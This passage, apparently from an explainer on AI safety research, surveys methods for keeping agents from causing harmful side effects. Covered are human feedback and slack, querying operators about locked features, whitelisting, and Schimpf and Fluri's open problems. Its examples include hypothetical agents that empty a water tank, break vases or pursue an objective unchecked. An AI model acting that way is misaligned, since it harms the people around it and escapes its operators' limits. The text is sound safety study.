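| Fast pump | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Moderate pump | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Normal pump | 6 | 0 | 4 |

To find the slack that avoids side effects completely, the algorithm plans the task once with every action available and once without the harmful ones, then subtracts the first result from the second, here $10 - 6 = 4$. If the task is impossible without the harmful actions, no slack is enough. The algorithm doesn't test whether the last improvement is worthwhile. In this example, a slack of 1 saves four units of water, but saving the remaining two takes another three units of electricity.

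With a slack of 0.5, the agent chooses the fast pump even if it empties the tank. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous. They also assume that an effect appears immediately and that the same action in the same state always produces it.

Tests of the method used two simulated worlds on 15-by-15 grids. In one, a robot could dirty surfaces by pushing a box over them. In the other, a car could splash people by driving fast through puddles. Severe effects had a penalty of 10 and mild ones had a penalty of 5.

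| Feedback | What the agent learns from | Result when the agent could avoid side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | Exact penalties for randomly chosen actions | Large reduction with 500 answers |
| Strict approval | A person rejects every harmful action | Large reduction with 500 answers |
| Lenient approval | A person rejects only severe harm | Mild effects remained |
| Corrections | A person interrupts and names a better action | Fewest examples needed |
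| Demonstrations | A person performs the whole task | More demonstrations did not always help |
| Exploration | A simulator reports penalties | Performed well after a reasonable number of runs |

Demonstrations gave the agent no information about situations the person never entered, and the agent treated any difference between its plan and the person's as harmful. Strict approval did worse when every route caused some harm, because it gave no information about which route was least bad. Avoiding side effects completely usually required a slack within 15% of the task's expected cost.

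The method depends on the agent being able to observe what makes an action harmful. When the researchers removed the type of surface from the box-pushing robot's observations, the robot couldn't distinguish harmless pushes from harmful ones. It received conflicting feedback on pushes that looked identical, and became worse at avoiding harm. The hall's agent would have the same problem if it couldn't observe the tank's level and operators objected to a fast pump only when the tank was low.

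People can get around this by changing the surroundings instead of the agent. In a second set of box-pushing tests, a designer had 24 changes to choose from, such as covering the rug or moving a vase. After watching at most five runs, the designer could choose one that prevented every side effect without altering the robot's route. In a driving test with potholes, the designer watched ten runs and had to consider every available change to prevent all the harm. Trying four varied changes only reduced the harm.

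In the server hall, engineers could connect the pump to a closed loop so it no longer drew from the tank, and the agent would then need no new row in its matrix. Somebody would still have to notice the problem, have the authority to change the plant, and check that the change doesn't interfere with other machines.

### Asking which changes are acceptable

Sometimes the agent can predict an effect but doesn't know whether anyone objects to it. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) let the agent ask a person. They divide the features of the world into free features, which the agent may change; locked features, which it may not; and unknown features, which it treats as locked until a person says otherwise. The agent's plan must never enter a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

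In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Two slower routes require the robot to move a box and open a door, and an even slower one requires it only to open the door. The robot doesn't need to ask about a third box or another door, because no good route would change them, whatever the person permitted.

To find the relevant features, the algorithm first plans as though the person would permit everything. It then locks the features that this plan changes, plans again, and continues until no new features appear. In the example, four features are relevant, which gives 16 possible combinations of permissions. The algorithm can skip 11 of them.

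Even a short list may be too long for a busy person. Suppose the agent may interrupt once and ask about at most $k$ features. For a question $q$, the greatest possible regret is

$$\max_{\pi'} \Big( V(\pi') - V_{\text{safe}}\big(q \cap F(\pi')\big) \Big)$$

where $F(\pi')$ is the set of unknown features that plan $\pi'$ changes, and $V_{\text{safe}}(G)$ is the value of the best plan that changes no unknown features outside $G$. The maximum covers plans that need at most $k$ permissions. The agent asks the question with the smallest greatest regret.

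Suppose the cooling agent may ask its operators about one feature. A plan that uses extra water is worth 10, a plan that dims the lights is worth 8, and its current safe plan is worth 3. If it asks about water, the worst outcome is that the operators refuse but would have allowed it to dim the lights, a loss of $8 - 3 = 5$. If it asks about the lights, it could miss out on the water plan, a loss of $10 - 3 = 7$. It therefore asks about water. The rule ignores probabilities, so the agent would still ask about water even if operators almost always refused it and almost always agreed to dim the lights.

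Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider an agent that starts without a safe plan. The agent tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

The 2018 method assumes that the agent knows exactly how its actions change every feature. If the agent's model has no feature for water, the agent can't ask about water. The method also uses the starting state as its baseline, so if the hall's temperature were locked and the weather warmed the hall slightly, no plan would satisfy the constraint.

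### Permitting only listed effects

A list of forbidden effects fails when somebody forgets a harmful one. TurnTrout (2018), in *Worrying about the Vase*, proposes whitelisting, which permits listed effects and penalises everything else. (TurnTrout is the pen name of Alexander Turner, who later introduced attainable utility preservation.)

The agent divides its surroundings into objects and estimates the probabilities of what each one is. Suppose it is 95% sure that an object is a vase, and after it moves, 95% sure that the object is broken glass. A probability of 0.9 has shifted from "vase" to "broken glass", and the agent receives a penalty proportional to that shift unless the whitelist allows the change. Each entry on the whitelist applies in one direction, so the list can allow mending a vase without allowing breaking one. A designer can compile it from examples of acceptable changes.

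TurnTrout tested whitelisting in 100 randomly generated grid worlds with imperfect object recognition. At reasonable levels of noise, the agent with a whitelist reached every goal without a side effect. An ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases.

| Type of effect | Forbid listed effects | Permit only listed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but nobody listed it | Allows it | Discourages it |
| Harmless, but nobody listed it | Allows it | Discourages it |
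| Missing from the agent's description of the world | Allows it | Allows it |

An incomplete whitelist therefore makes the agent miss opportunities, whereas an incomplete list of forbidden effects can let it cause harm. But a whitelist can't cover changes that the agent has no way to describe. TurnTrout gives the example of passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive, which erases the data but leaves it looking like a hard drive. The hall's tank is also still a tank when it is empty. Whitelists work better for software agents, whose changes a program can log.

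An agent's understanding of an object can also change. If it comes to regard a floor as a collection of separate tiles, it may no longer count removing one tile as breaking the floor. The tested version can also miss slow damage because it discounts small changes in belief as noise.

TurnTrout considers clinginess, his name for interference, a more serious problem. A whitelisted agent might go as far as putting objects in protective storage. The inaction baseline helps, but the agent is still penalized when people respond to its work. A commenter on the post objects that whitelisting could make an AI with good goals behave badly, which a safeguard shouldn't do.

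In reply to a question about Zhang and colleagues' method, TurnTrout says whitelisting has the advantage of letting an agent accept an unlisted effect in return for a large reward. This is a weakness when a monitored variable has a strict limit.

### Three requirements for a usable method

In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri set three requirements for methods that have to work outside small test worlds. They argue, without experiments, that relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and the future tasks method each fail at least one of these requirements.

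A method should guarantee safety from an agent's first action in the real world, and state the conditions it needs and the side effects it prevents. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both must estimate values through exploration, so they may offer little protection at the start. The feedback method doesn't guarantee early safety either, because its guarantee limits the loss on the task, not the side effects. A whitelist can be ready before the first action, but a large enough reward can outweigh its penalty. Zhang and colleagues' agent comes closest, because it changes only permitted features from the start, provided its model is complete.

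A method should also work when the agent sees only part of the world and small errors grow over time. Under those conditions the agent can't have a perfect model, so Zhang and colleagues' guarantee, which depends on one, doesn't hold. TurnTrout's agent can tolerate noisy object recognition but can miss slow changes. Changing the agent's environment doesn't require the agent to model side effects, but the person making the changes has to predict the agent's behaviour from a few runs.

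Finally, a method must not block every large effect, because some are necessary. Schimpf and Fluri's example is an AI that must take drastic action to stop a dangerous AI, but the same problem arises with a fire in the server hall. An agent that must leave the water tank alone can't use it to fight the fire. Operators who foresee the emergency can give permission in advance, through a whitelist or an answer to a question. One commenter suggests that the agent stop and consult a supervisor whenever its task conflicts with avoiding side effects. Someone replies that almost every decision involves some conflict, so the supervisor could end up making nearly all the decisions.

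The future tasks method, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020, may fail in such an emergency. It rewards an agent for preserving its ability to do later tasks, but only tasks that would have been possible if nobody had switched the agent on. Schimpf and Fluri imagine a case in which a hostile AI would have wrecked the world without the agent. No later task would have been possible, so the agent gets no reward for preserving anything and pursues its original objective unchecked. Similarly, if a fire would have destroyed the hall without the cooling agent, an agent that put the fire out would have no further incentive to protect the hall.
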